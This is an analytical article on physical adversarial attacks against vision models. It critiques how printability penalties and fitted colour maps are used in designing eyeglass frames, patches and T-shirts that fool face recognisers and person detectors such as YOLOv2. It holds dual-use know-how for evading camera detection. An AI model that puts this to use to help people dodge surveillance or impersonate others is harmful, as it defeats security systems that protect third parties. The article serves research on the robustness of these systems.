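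With a short list the two formulas can give almost the same number. Take the pure blue pixel (0, 0, 1) and three printable colours, a dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) and the muted blue (0.2, 0.25, 0.5). The muted blue is closest, at

$$\sqrt{0.2^2+0.25^2+0.5^2}\approx0.594.$$

The distance to the grey is 0.911 and the distance to the red is 1.082. All three distances multiply to 0.585, so both scores round to 0.59. They match only because the distances to the grey and the red happen to multiply to nearly 1. The same list gives quite different scores for other pixels.

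| Pixel | Distance to grey | Distance to red | Distance to muted blue | Nearest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure blue (0, 0, 1) | 0.911 | 1.082 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.585 |
| Green (0.4, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.787 | 0.678 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.330 |
| Dark blue (0.15, 0.175, 0.3) | 0.219 | 0.560 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.027 |

The green is slightly farther from its nearest listed colour than the pure blue is from its own, but the green's product is only a little more than half as large. The product depends on the distance to every listed colour, including those that don't affect whether the printer can make the colour being scored.

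Longer lists make the difference extreme. If a pixel is 0.6 from each of 30 colours, the nearest-colour score is 0.6, but the product is

$$0.6^{30}\approx 2.2\times10^{-7},$$

or about 2 in 10 million. The gradient is

$$\nabla NPS_{product}=\Big(\prod_k d_k\Big)\sum_k\frac{u_k}{d_k},$$

where u_k is an arrow of length 1 pointing from colour k towards the pixel. Even if all 30 arrows pointed the same way, the gradient would have a length of only 0.000011. The nearest-colour score has a gradient of length 1, about 90,000 times as long. A pixel can therefore be clearly unprintable and feel almost no pull from the product.

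Distances above 1 have the opposite effect. Thirty distances of 1.2 multiply to about 237, so a pixel in a far corner of the colour cube can receive a very large penalty while a less extreme pixel receives almost none. Changing the colour scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies the nearest-colour score by 255, but it multiplies the product of 30 distances by about 10⁷².

A weight that suits one formula can thus be useless for the other. Suppose all 3,260 pixels of the frames were 0.6 from each of 30 listed colours. With the 2016 weight of 0.25, the product would add less than 0.0002 to the total loss, too little to have a noticeable effect. The nearest-colour score would add about 490 and overwhelm the attack loss, which as published can change by at most 1 per photograph, or 30 to 50 over the whole set. The paper doesn't list its 30 colours, so readers can't tell how strongly the penalty acted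 on the real frames.

Measuring more of a printer's colours brings the nearest-colour score closer to the distance between the pixel and the closest colour the printer can make, but it makes the product of distances a worse penalty. With 10,000 distances of 0.6, the product would be about 10⁻²²¹⁸, which a computer's ordinary number format rounds to zero. Sharif and colleagues shortened their list to save time, but the product could hardly have worked with the full one.

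### Kinks and gaps in the nearest-colour score

The nearest-colour score also has a problem, because its gradient changes abruptly. The dark blue in the table lies exactly halfway between the grey and the muted blue. A tiny step towards either colour makes it the nearest, and the penalty then pulls the pixel towards it with full force. The gradient also changes abruptly at each listed colour. The pull keeps its full strength until the pixel reaches the colour, so an optimiser with a fixed step size will overshoot and jump back and forth.

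Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, give this lack of smoothness and the difficulty of choosing a weight as reasons to avoid the score. Shrestha and colleagues smooth the minimum so that more than one ink receives a gradient. Kinks alone are probably not a serious obstacle, since gradient methods work on many neural networks that also have them. The penalty also has a minimum at every listed colour, which may do more harm. A pixel that has settled at the grey must pass through more heavily penalised colours to reach the muted blue, even if the muted blue would make a better attack.

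Those colours in between may be printable. A printer that can make both the grey and the muted blue can probably make something close to the dark blue by varying its ink coverage, but the nearest-colour score still gives the dark blue a penalty of 0.219. Because the list has only 30 colours, much of the penalty may come from colours that would print well.

Both formulas measure distance in RGB, which matches neither human perception nor the network's sensitivity. RGB distance is still useful when the designer also corrects the print with the map m, because the correction selects the request whose printed colour is closest to the design in RGB. The remaining error is then the distance to the nearest printable colour, and the nearest-colour score gives an upper limit on it if the list and the map come from the same measurements. Without the map, the printer's profile determines the substitute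 colour, which may be much farther from the design.

### When the attack outweighs the penalty

However the designer computes the score, a penalty discourages unprintable colours but does not exclude them. Changing a pixel from the muted blue to pure blue raises the nearest-colour score by 0.594, which adds 0.148 to the total loss at a weight of 0.25. If the change lowers the attack loss by 0.2, the total falls and the optimiser keeps the pure blue. But the attack loss was calculated for a colour that the camera will never record. On paper the pixel becomes the muted blue or something worse, and the gain of 0.2 may disappear.

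The nearest-colour penalty rises at a constant rate as a pixel moves away from a listed colour, so a pixel at the muted blue leaves it only if the attack loss would fall by more than 0.25 per unit of distance. Raising the weight keeps more pixels on the list but leaves the attack with less choice, the difficulty Feng and colleagues reported with their road-sign stickers. A low total score doesn't guarantee a printable design, because a few pixels can be far outside the gamut while many are well within it. The unprintable pixels are also likely to be the ones the attack depends on most, since only a large gain could have outweighed the penalty.

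### Results on three faces

Sharif and colleagues cut out the printed frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair, and fixed them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore them in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. In the table, "confident" means that the network gave the target a probability above 0.85 (ten-person network) or 0.90 (143-person network). An operator might set such thresholds to reject doubtful matches.

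| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Taken for target | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif, larger frames | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
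| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

These are strong results for prints, but they come from twelve attacks, and the photographs within a session are very similar. The differences between rows are probably due more to the faces than to the ink. Sharif's standard frames didn't fool the ten-person network in any photograph, and he needed frames covering 10 per cent of the image to fool it. He was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

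The dodging rates also lack a control. The researchers checked that the networks recognised the wearers without glasses, but they didn't photograph them in glasses with an ordinary pattern. When they tried randomly coloured glasses on image files against Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, some dodging attempts succeeded immediately. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) later measured this effect on image files for two networks of similar design. Before extra training with glasses, unoptimised frames caused a wrong identification 7.81 per cent of the time in the ten-person network and 26.87 per cent in the 143-person network. If the larger 2016 network behaved similarly, the net success rate of dodging attacks on it was nearer 73 than 100 per cent. The impersonation rates need much less adjustment, because ordinary glasses produced a chosen identity less than 1 per cent of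 the time.

Every pair of frames printed in the 2016 experiments used both the penalty and the colour correction, along with the smoothness term and the set of varied photographs. The results show that this combination can work, but not how much the penalty weakened the attack or how much it contributed to the success.

### Replacing the list with a solid

In the follow-up, Sharif and colleagues trained a neural network to generate patterns that resembled real glasses and fooled the face recogniser. They dropped the penalty from the design process and measured the gamut again, still with an Epson XP-830. This time they printed an image containing all 2²⁴ RGB values, photographed it, and computed the convex hull of the recorded colours, which is the smallest solid without dents containing them all. They then moved every colour in their example glasses to the closest point in the hull.

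The hull fills the gaps between listed colours because it contains every point between any two of them. The dark blue halfway between the grey and the muted blue now counts as printable. But the hull can also include colours the printer can't produce, since a real gamut may have dents and a few noisy camera pixels can push the hull's surface outwards.

The researchers applied the hull only to the generator's training examples, so the generator could still produce colours outside it. Some impersonations failed, mainly because many pixels were close to pure black or pure white. These colours are hard to reproduce because black ink still reflects some light, and white paper rarely gives the camera its maximum reading in all three channels.

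The follow-up also repeated the 2016 attack on four networks. The old attack dodged recognition in 67 per cent of video frames on average, against 97 per cent for the new method, and impersonated the target in 31 per cent, against 70. Its dodging rate averaged 95 per cent for Bhagavatula and Bauer but only 9 per cent for Sharif, so most of the shortfall came from one wearer. The impersonation figures are biased towards the new method, because whenever it failed on a target, the researchers drew another at random. They went through 22 targets to obtain the twelve reported results. Since the new method also differed in how it generated and selected its patterns, the comparison doesn't show whether a hull is better than a penalty.

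For tests in light between about 110 and 850 lux, Sharif and colleagues fitted polynomials that predicted how the frames' colours would change with room brightness, and used them during training. Without this step, Sharif's own average dodging rate fell from 88 to 40 per cent, though with only four networks the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06).

The most direct evidence about printability comes from a statistical model of all the photographs in the follow-up's physical tests. The model related success to head angle, lighting, the network and the NPS of the printed frames, which was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The odds of success at the highest NPS were 0.34 times the odds at the lowest. For instance, if the most printable frames succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the least printable would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, other conditions being equal.

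This supports the idea that unprintable colours weaken an attack, but frames with high scores may also have failed for other reasons. For example, a difficult target may push the optimiser towards extreme colours and would be hard to impersonate even with a perfect printer. The rescaling may also exaggerate the influence of a few frames. If the researchers used their original product of distances, one pair with very extreme colours could set the top of the scale and leave most of the others close to zero.

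## Person-detector patches and whether the penalty helps

Each pair of eyeglass frames had to work for only one wearer. Thys and colleagues instead attacked a detector that has to find any person in any pose and clothing. They designed a patch about 40 cm square that someone could hold in front of their body to avoid detection. They kept the non-printability score (NPS) as one of their losses and published their code, and many later projects adopted the same combination of losses. Few of those projects describe measuring a printer, and hardly any tested whether the NPS improves a print.

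### The recipe of 2019

The detector, YOLOv2, proposes boxes that may contain objects. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains anything at all, and a class score for each kind of object. The patch minimises

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}.$$

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, L_tv is the smoothness term from the eyeglass study, and L_nps is the nearest-colour version of the NPS. The patch starts as random pixels. The program pastes it onto people in the INRIA pedestrian photographs and adjusts it to lower L. It also varies the patch's size, brightness and contrast, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and adds noise.

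Thys and colleagues write that the score reflects how well "a common printer" can reproduce the colours. They don't name a printer or explain where their list of printable colours came from, and they say only that they determined the weights α and β empirically.

On image files, they compared patches by recall, the share of people that the detector still found. Recall was 87.14 per cent with a patch of random noise and 26.46 per cent with the best patch, so net attack success was about 61 percentage points. The choice of attack loss mattered a great deal, as a patch that minimised the class score instead of the objectness score left recall at 77.58 per cent. This setting also caused confusion in the public code. In a note on a change to the settings file, *patch_config.py*, Van Ranst (2019) explains that reproducing the paper means minimising the objectness score, not the class score.

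The physical test was much less detailed. The researchers filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it seemed to work quite well if it was positioned correctly. They gave no success rate and didn't film a printed noise patch or a patch designed without the penalty.

### Colour lists without a printer

The survey *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) calls the score "frequently employed" and describes it as an indicator of the distance between a digital patch and its physical version from a standard printer. But the score compares the digital patch with a list of printable colours, without measuring the physical patch, so it stays the same when a designer switches to a printer with a smaller gamut.

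Wei and colleagues write that the penalty makes printed colours more accurate and the attack more robust. Their formula also squares the distance to the nearest colour, although they credit it to Sharif and colleagues, who multiplied distances. With squaring, the pull on a pixel at distance d from a listed colour is proportional to d, so it weakens as the pixel approaches that colour. This avoids the overshooting that the unsquared distance can cause, but it also means that small departures from the list are barely penalised.

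Software makes a colour list easy to reuse. *CAMOLO*, a toolkit for camouflage patches, extends the code from 2019. Another patch generator, listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms, has an optional printability setting and includes a file of colours for it. The colours in such a file depend on the printer, material and camera used to produce it, so the file may be a poor guide to other setups. Even black and white may not print equally accurately on every setup. Leonenkova and colleagues consider them easier to print accurately than other colours, whereas Sharif and colleagues blamed pixels close to pure black or white for some of their failures.

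In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the penalty in shops that rely on cameras to identify products at checkout. They credit it to Sharif and colleagues but don't describe measuring their own printer. Their published formula omits the step that selects the nearest colour, so it doesn't specify which listed colour each pixel should match.

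Their prints nevertheless worked fairly well. On a shelf under a webcam, patches meant to hide a product succeeded in 69.1 per cent of frames for snacks and 77.6 per cent for fruit. Printed noise patches, used as a control, caused errors in only four of 150 frames for snacks and two of 150 for fruit, so the attack patches' success rates were about 66 and 76 percentage points higher. The control tested only one product of each type, but covering part of the packaging is unlikely to explain the result. Patches meant to make the detector report a different product succeeded much less often, at about 10 per cent for both types.

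These results show that a patch can still work after printing without any reported calibration, but not that the penalty helped, because every patch used it. Na and colleagues varied the weight of another term, which moves the patch's colours closer to those of the target product. Raising that weight from zero increased the success rate of one digital attack from 44 per cent to at most 48 per cent. Testing a range of NPS weights in the same way, and printing a patch at each one, would have measured how much the penalty helps or harms the attack.

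### A measured list for a T-shirt

Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, did measure their printer's colours. They followed the palette procedure from the eyeglass study, using a phone as the camera, and likewise kept 30 colours. They printed three patches, each 30 cm square, on white cotton T-shirts. They name the printer but don't say whether they also printed the palette on cotton.

To check the colours, Tan and colleagues compared hue histograms from before and after printing. A hue histogram counts how many pixels fall into each part of the colour wheel, such as red, green or blue. The three patches scored between 0.82 and 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that the penalty had greatly reduced the colour loss. But they had no patch made without the penalty for comparison, so the similarity might have been just as high without it.

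Hue is also a weak test of colour accuracy. Pure blue (0, 0, 255) and navy (0, 0, 128) have the same hue in the colour space used for the histograms, but are about 57 units apart in CIELAB. A printer could turn every pure blue into navy without lowering the similarity. The histogram doesn't record position either, so swapping the two colours in a half-red, half-green patch changes every pixel but leaves the histogram the same.

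The most effective T-shirt design hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 56.87 per cent of 160 images taken at 2 to 4 metres. None of the designs worked at 8 to 10 metres. The researchers attribute this to the patches appearing smaller and more blurred, which better colours would not have prevented. They report no success rate for a T-shirt with an ordinary pattern, so readers cannot calculate net attack success.

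Tan and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.01, from a range of 0 to 0.05 that they based on earlier work. Na and colleagues used 1.0, with a weight of 3.0 on the attack loss. Comparing these values requires knowing whether the penalty is a sum over pixels or an average. Na and colleagues define it as an average. Tan and colleagues write it as a sum, but they also write their smoothness term as a sum and report values of about 0.013 for it. A sum that low over 90,000 pixels would mean an almost blank patch, so their program probably averages both terms.

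If so, a patch whose pixels are on average 0.2 from the nearest listed colour adds only

$$0.01\times0.2=0.002$$

to the total loss. In the store attack, the same distance would add 0.2. With the lower weight, even a tiny improvement in a detection score can outweigh the penalty, and the optimiser may mostly ignore the list, however carefully somebody measured it.

Tan and colleagues also report that brighter patches differed more from their prints, and that this required a lower weight. This is odd, because lowering the weight gives the optimiser more freedom to use unprintable colours. It would make sense if their list contained many bright colours that printed badly on the T-shirt, but they don't explain it.

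### Cost on the file, gain on the print

A penalty can make a patch weaker as an image file and still be worthwhile if the patch loses less strength in printing. Let D₀ and D₁ be the success rates of the files without and with the penalty, and P₀ and P₁ the rates of their prints. The penalty's net benefit is

$$P_1-P_0=\big[(D_0-P_0)-(D_1-P_1)\big]-(D_0-D_1).$$

The square brackets contain the reduction in printing losses, and the last term is how much the penalty lowers the result on the file. For example, suppose a patch without the penalty falls from 80 per cent on the file to 40 per cent in print, and one with it falls from 70 to 55. The penalty lowers the file's result by 10 points but reduces the printing loss from 40 points to 15, so the print gains 15 points overall.

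In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested patch files with and without the penalty on YOLOv2, using the INRIA test photographs. They measured average precision (AP), which summarises how many people the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, over a range of confidence thresholds. A lower AP means a stronger attack. They treated the detector's output on clean photographs as the correct answers, so AP without a patch was 100 by definition.

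| Patch | AP |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.23 |
| Thys patch, with NPS | 24.97 |
| Patch made by the Thys method without NPS | 44.60 |
| Superpixel patch, 4,000 clusters, without NPS | 22.23 |
| Superpixel patch, 3,600 clusters, without NPS | 16.28 |

The patch without the penalty was almost 20 points weaker. At face value, the penalty improved the attack when the patch was tested as a digital file. Bagley and colleagues conclude more cautiously that leaving the penalty out does not help.

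The size and direction of the difference are surprising. Let A be the attack loss plus the smoothness term. If δ₀ is the patch that minimises A, and δ₁ is the patch that minimises A plus the penalty, then

$$A(\delta_0)\le A(\delta_1),$$

because δ₀ has the lowest A of all patches, including δ₁. With perfect optimisation, removing the penalty therefore cannot make A worse on the training images. Real optimisers can get stuck, and a penalty may steer them to a better solution or stop the patch from fitting the training photographs too closely. AP also differs from the loss, which follows only the highest objectness score. A real benefit is possible, but if the penalty's weight in 2019 was anywhere near 0.01, it is hard to see how removing it could account for 20 points.

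Differences in training are a more likely explanation. The patch with the penalty appears to be the one that Thys and colleagues published, the best of several they had tried. Bagley and colleagues generated the patch without it themselves as a control. They don't say that they matched the starting pixels, the number of training steps or the optimiser settings, and they report one AP for each patch without repeating the training.

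The superpixel patches, the paper's main subject, give a rough idea of how much AP can vary. During training, the program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into clusters and gives each cluster a single colour, so that the pattern survives shrinking. The two superpixel patches in the table differ only in their number of clusters, yet their AP differs by 6 points, although the researchers found no further improvement beyond about 1,000 clusters. If retraining alone can shift AP that much, comparing one patch of each kind can't reliably reveal a small effect of the penalty. The 20-point difference is larger, but other differences in training could still have caused it.

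AP also depends on how the researchers score the detections. On the same test set and type of detector, Tan and colleagues report an AP of 12.59 for the Thys patch and 80.68, instead of 100, for clean photographs. Their own patch for YOLOv2 alone, which used the measured colours, reached 15.02. Using the measured colours may therefore have weakened the digital patch only slightly, but the two patches also differed in their attack losses and simulated distortions.

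These digital results can't show how NPS affects a printed patch. In their physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen in front of cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so they left the penalty out of their own patches as unnecessary. Their superpixel patches beat the Thys patch at most distances. A patch designed without the penalty can therefore work well on a screen, but the superpixels may be the reason, and the colours were never printed.

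### Blaming the penalty for weak prints

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the penalty caused their printed patches to fail. They tried to make a robot car mistake other traffic signs for stop signs by placing a patch on a second robot car nearby. They displayed most of their patches on a screen, but also optimised some with NPS and printed them for comparison with the method of Thys and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a stop sign in place of the real sign with confidence above 0.5, and evaluated about 1,000 frames for each sign.

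| Real sign | Fixed patch on a screen | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| Turn | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| Pedestrian | 15.2% | 2.0% |

Chahe and colleagues argue that the penalty weakened the attack by restricting the available colours, and that it failed to reflect how the patch would look in the real world. If the restriction was too severe, the patch should already have been weak as an image file. If the list of printable colours didn't match what the camera recorded, the patch could have been strong as a file and failed only after printing. Chahe and colleagues don't report how the printed patches performed as files, so their results don't separate the two problems.

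The screen and printed patches differed in more than the penalty. The researchers trained the screen patches through a neural network that imitated the colours their camera recorded from the screen, but they describe no equivalent measurements for paper. When they left this network out, the screen patches still worked in simulation, but their success on the real screen fell to zero. Those patches had no printability penalty, so ignoring the colour changes between the file and the camera was enough to ruin the attack, and this may also be why the prints failed.

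### The missing print

The studies use different detectors and measures, so results in the same column can't be compared, but the table shows which tests each study ran.

| Study | File without NPS | File with NPS | Print without NPS | Print with NPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Not reported | 26.46% recall | Not reported | Filmed, no rate |
| Tan and colleagues, best T-shirt on YOLOv2 | Not reported | AP 13.19 | Not reported | 56.87% success |
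| Chahe and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 1.3–3.0% success |
| Na and colleagues, hiding snacks | Not reported | About 91% success | Not reported | 69.1% success |
| Bagley and colleagues | AP 44.60 | AP 24.97 | Not reported | Not reported |

No published experiment seems to have printed matched patches with and without NPS. The correlation in the follow-up to the eyeglass study is still the most direct evidence that less printable colours weaken a print, but it doesn't show that adding the penalty would have helped. Shrestha and colleagues compared matched palettes, which tests a strict limit on colours, not a penalty. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) adds NPS only for the physical attack, so the penalty and the printing change together and their effects can't be separated.

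A suitable experiment would take fairly little work. The researchers could train several patches at each of a few penalty weights, including zero, with the same starting pixels, photographs and number of steps. They could then print all the patches on the same material and photograph them in one session, along with a printed noise patch. Testing the digital patches as well would separate any effectiveness lost to the penalty from its benefit in printing.

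Two more colour lists would make the result easier to interpret. One could be copied from another project, to show whether it matters that most designers don't measure their own printer. The other could contain 30 randomly chosen colours, which would restrict the optimiser without regard to what the printer can produce. If patches trained with the random list printed as well as those trained with the measured list, the benefit would come mostly from restricting the colours, rather than from their printability.

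## An adversarial T-shirt and a fitted colour map

A penalty on unprintable colours doesn't predict what the camera will record in their place. In *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt to try to hide a walking person from YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues had attacked. In this version, Xu, Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between digital and printed colours as random noise. For the 2020 revision, published as *Adversarial T-shirt!*, they measured the difference on a real shirt and built it into the optimisation as a colour map.

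The map avoids both of their objections to the non-printability score (NPS), because it needs no weight and a polynomial is smooth.

The random noise in the first version was a poor substitute for a printer's steady colour shift, because errors drawn separately for each pixel largely cancel over an area. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) reports that, in simulation, a random colour drift of 20 per cent lowered an ordinary patch's attack rate only from 89.4 to 83.3 per cent. The same drift lowered a much darker patch's rate from 74.2 to 27.3 per cent, so random errors can matter when a patch has little brightness. Neither figure measures the effect of a steady shift.

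### Ten terms and 960 colours

Xu and colleagues printed a colour chart on a T-shirt, photographed it with an iPhone X and paired 960 of the photographed colours with their digital originals. They then fitted a quadratic polynomial that predicts the photographed colour from the digital one. With R, G and B as the digital values, scaled from 0 to 1, the usual quadratic for the photographed blue value B′ has ten terms:

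$$B'=a_0+a_1R+a_2G+a_3B+a_4R^2+a_5G^2+a_6B^2+a_7RG+a_8RB+a_9GB$$

Photographed red and green each have their own ten coefficients, making 30 in all. The paper's appendix calls the method quadratic polynomial regression but doesn't give the terms, the coefficients or the size of the remaining error. Some versions of the method leave out the constant a₀ or the products of two channels, and either omission would matter here. Black ink on cloth still reflects some light, so digital black should map to a value above zero, which only the constant makes possible. The products let the effect of one channel depend on another, as it does when inks overlap.

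The fit chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error over the chart,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{960}\lVert m(d_i)-p_i\rVert^2,$$

where dᵢ is a digital colour, pᵢ is its photographed colour and m is the map. Although the formula squares the colour values, it only multiplies the coefficients by known numbers and adds the results. The best coefficients therefore come from solving ten linear equations for each channel, with no risk of getting stuck in a poor solution. With 96 measured colours for every coefficient in a channel, a crease or a speck of dirt in one cell has little influence.

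Here is a prediction with invented coefficients:

$$B'=0.10+0.02R+0.06G+0.70B-0.02R^2-0.04G^2-0.30B^2+0.02RG+0.10RB+0.20GB$$

For the digital colour (0.2, 0.4, 0.8), the constant and the three linear terms add up to 0.688. The squares subtract 0.199 and the products add 0.082, which gives B′ ≈ 0.57, so the blue value falls from 204 to about 145 on the 8-bit scale. The same formula gives a blue value of 0.10 for black, 0.84 for white and 0.50 for pure blue (0, 0, 1), so this imaginary shirt looks duller than the file at both ends of the scale.

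### Placing the map in the optimisation

The pattern δ stays in digital colours throughout. At each step the program adds a little noise v to it, warps it to follow the folds of the shirt, and converts the result to predicted camera colours. It then pastes the pattern onto a person in a video frame. In outline, the image that reaches the detector is

$$x'=t_{env}\big(\text{background}+t(\text{person}+m(w(\delta+v)))\big).$$

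Here w is the cloth warp, t applies random changes such as scaling and blur to the person, and t_env changes the brightness of the whole frame. The attack loss is based on the detector's highest "person" confidence among the boxes that overlap the wearer enough. The total loss also includes a smoothness term.

Once the map has been fitted, its coefficients stay fixed and only δ changes. The chain rule carries the gradient back through it. For a pixel's digital blue value,

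$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial B}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial R'}\frac{\partial R'}{\partial B}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial G'}\frac{\partial G'}{\partial B}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial B'}\frac{\partial B'}{\partial B}.$$

The detector supplies the first factor in each product and the polynomial supplies the second. In the invented example,

$$\frac{\partial B'}{\partial B}=0.70-0.60B+0.10R+0.20G,$$

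which is 0.32 at (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) and 0.10 at (0, 0, 1). Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of photographed blue, and ignore the other two channels. It then falls by 0.16 per unit of digital blue at the first colour and by only 0.05 at the second. The optimiser has less reason to change a saturated blue, because the camera would record less of the change.

The smoothness term is computed on the digital colours, before the map is applied. It therefore penalises the difference between two neighbouring blues even when both would print as the same colour. Where the map is nearly flat, the attack's gradient is weak and the smoothness term can outweigh it. Xu and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each value's step to the recent size of its gradient. This can speed up changes to a pixel with a weak gradient, but it doesn't change the relative contributions of the attack and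 the smoothness term to that gradient.

The designer sends the shirt maker δ rather than the predicted colours m(δ), because the real printer and camera will change the colours. Sharif and colleagues had to invert their map to find the colours to request from the printer for a finished design. Putting the map inside the loss makes that step unnecessary.

### Why a penalty may no longer be needed

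Even with a penalty, the optimiser may choose pure blue over a muted blue for a gain that disappears in print. An accurate map prevents this because the program computes the attack loss for the colour that the camera will record. If pure blue prints as the muted blue, both produce the same predicted photograph, so there is no false gain for a penalty weight to outweigh.

The map's main advantage is that it penalises a colour only to the extent that printing weakens the attack. This is a better argument for the map than either of the objections to NPS. A pattern may contain any number of unprintable digital colours if their printed substitutes fool the detector, and it may use printable colours that aren't on a list of 30. The map doesn't remove all tuning, because the smoothness term still needs a weight.

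All of this depends on the accuracy of the map. The optimiser searches for colours that lower the predicted loss, so it tends to find those where the map errs in the attacker's favour. The error at the colours in the finished pattern can therefore be larger than the average over the chart. Xu and colleagues show the predicted chart beside the photographed one. They could have measured the match by fitting the map to all but a hundred or so of the 960 pairs and reporting the error on the rest. Measuring the colours of the finished shirt would have been a harder test.

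### A curve in place of a plateau

Many digital colours outside the gamut print alike, so the true map is flat there. A quadratic can't be flat across a region unless it is flat everywhere.

Take an imaginary printer for which the photographed blue rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.5 as the digital blue rises from 0 to 0.6, and then stays at 0.5. The least-squares quadratic over the whole range from 0 to 1 is

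$$B'=-0.04+1.26B-0.72B^2.$$

| Digital blue | Photographed blue | Quadratic prediction | True slope | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 beyond this point | 0.40 |
| 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.18 |

The predicted values have an error of at most 0.043, or about 11 levels out of 255, but the slopes are much less accurate. Between digital blue values of 0.6 and 0.875, the optimiser can raise the predicted blue by 0.05 when the photographed blue would not change. Above 0.875 the fitted curve bends down, so an optimiser set to increase the photographed blue reduces the digital blue. This moves the pixel back towards the gamut, much as a penalty would, but only because the curve has the wrong shape.

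A more faithful colour map would have zero gradient on the plateau. A mild penalty might therefore still help the search there, even though the attack loss no longer needs one to be accurate.

A colour map can also fit the chart well and still be wrong for colours outside the chart's range. If the chart for the imaginary printer had stopped at a digital blue of 0.6, the best fit would have been the straight line B′ = 0.83B. This line would have matched every measured colour perfectly but predicted 0.83 for full blue, where the camera records 0.50. An attack that benefits from strong colours will use colours beyond the chart's range.

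A higher-degree polynomial can follow a plateau more closely. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, adopted the colour calibration from the T-shirt study but used a sixth-degree polynomial, fitted to colours printed on cloth. With all its mixed terms, a sixth-degree polynomial in three channels has 84 coefficients per output. They printed 729 colours and used half of them to choose the degree. If they fitted the polynomial to the other half alone, they had only about four colours per coefficient. With so many coefficients, a polynomial can fit noise in the measurements and swing widely outside their range. Choosing the degree on separate colours guards against fitting the noise. The chart may also have covered the whole colour cube, since 729 is 9 × 9 × 9, which suggests nine levels per channel.

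The fitting error can also be measured in different colour spaces. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), which calibrated a projector instead of a printer, found that regression in CIELAB reproduced colours more accurately than regression in RGB. *TRAP* later replaced the polynomial with a small neural network, but it still mapped each input colour to a single output colour.

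### One shirt, one phone, one light

A map of this kind takes only R, G and B as input, so it gives the same output for a digital colour wherever that colour appears on the shirt. It cannot account for neighbouring colours, which affect the photographed colour because ink spreads and the lens blurs, or for folds, which make one side of a crease darker than the other.

The fitted numbers are also specific to the fabric, phone and light in the chart photograph. Xu and colleagues filmed their main physical tests with an iPhone X, the same model that had photographed the chart, so those tests give little evidence of how the T-shirt would perform with a different camera. They allowed for some variation in light by shifting the brightness by up to 0.1 either way and multiplying the contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, but their list of random changes does not include the colour of the light. A yellower lamp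 might lower the photographed blue in the worked example from 0.57 to 0.45 and barely change the red, an effect that a change in overall brightness does not reproduce.

*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) shows this dependence for a patch printed on ordinary paper. The photographed patch was less saturated than the file, and its appearance varied greatly with the surroundings and the camera. Unlike the real print, a simple digital imitation of it attacked about as well as the original file in the same position.

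One remedy is to correct for the lighting separately in each scene. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that adds simulated patches to photographs of road signs, compares a sign's known colours with its colours in the photograph and applies the resulting transform to the patch. The researchers tried polynomial transforms of degree zero to three, applying them to quantities such as lightness instead of to red, green and blue separately, to avoid changing the patch's hue. This method reproduces the light on the sign but not the printer's errors, so a shirt designer would still need a measured colour map. It also requires an object of known colours in the scene, such as a road sign, and a street full of pedestrians usually doesn't provide one.

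### How much the shirt hid

Xu and colleagues printed three patterns on white T-shirts of the same style and tested them against YOLOv2. They made the first with their full method and the second with the same program without the cloth warp. For the third, they ran the public code of Thys and colleagues on their own training videos, with the pattern set to the same size.

| Pattern | Digital | Printed, all scenes | Indoors | Outdoors | New people and places |
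|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74% | 57% | 64% | 47% | 59% |
| Without cloth warp | 48% | 37% | 39% | 36% | 34% |
| Thys patch | 24% | 18% | 19% | 17% | 17% |

The tests of printed shirts used 24 videos totalling 928 frames. Each video showed two people, one in the adversarial shirt and one in ordinary clothes. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the person in the shirt and found the other. At the threshold used, the detector found over 97 per cent of people in normal clothing, so ordinary misses can explain only about 3 points of the 57 per cent success rate. A shirt with a bright, unoptimised pattern would have been a closer control than ordinary clothes.

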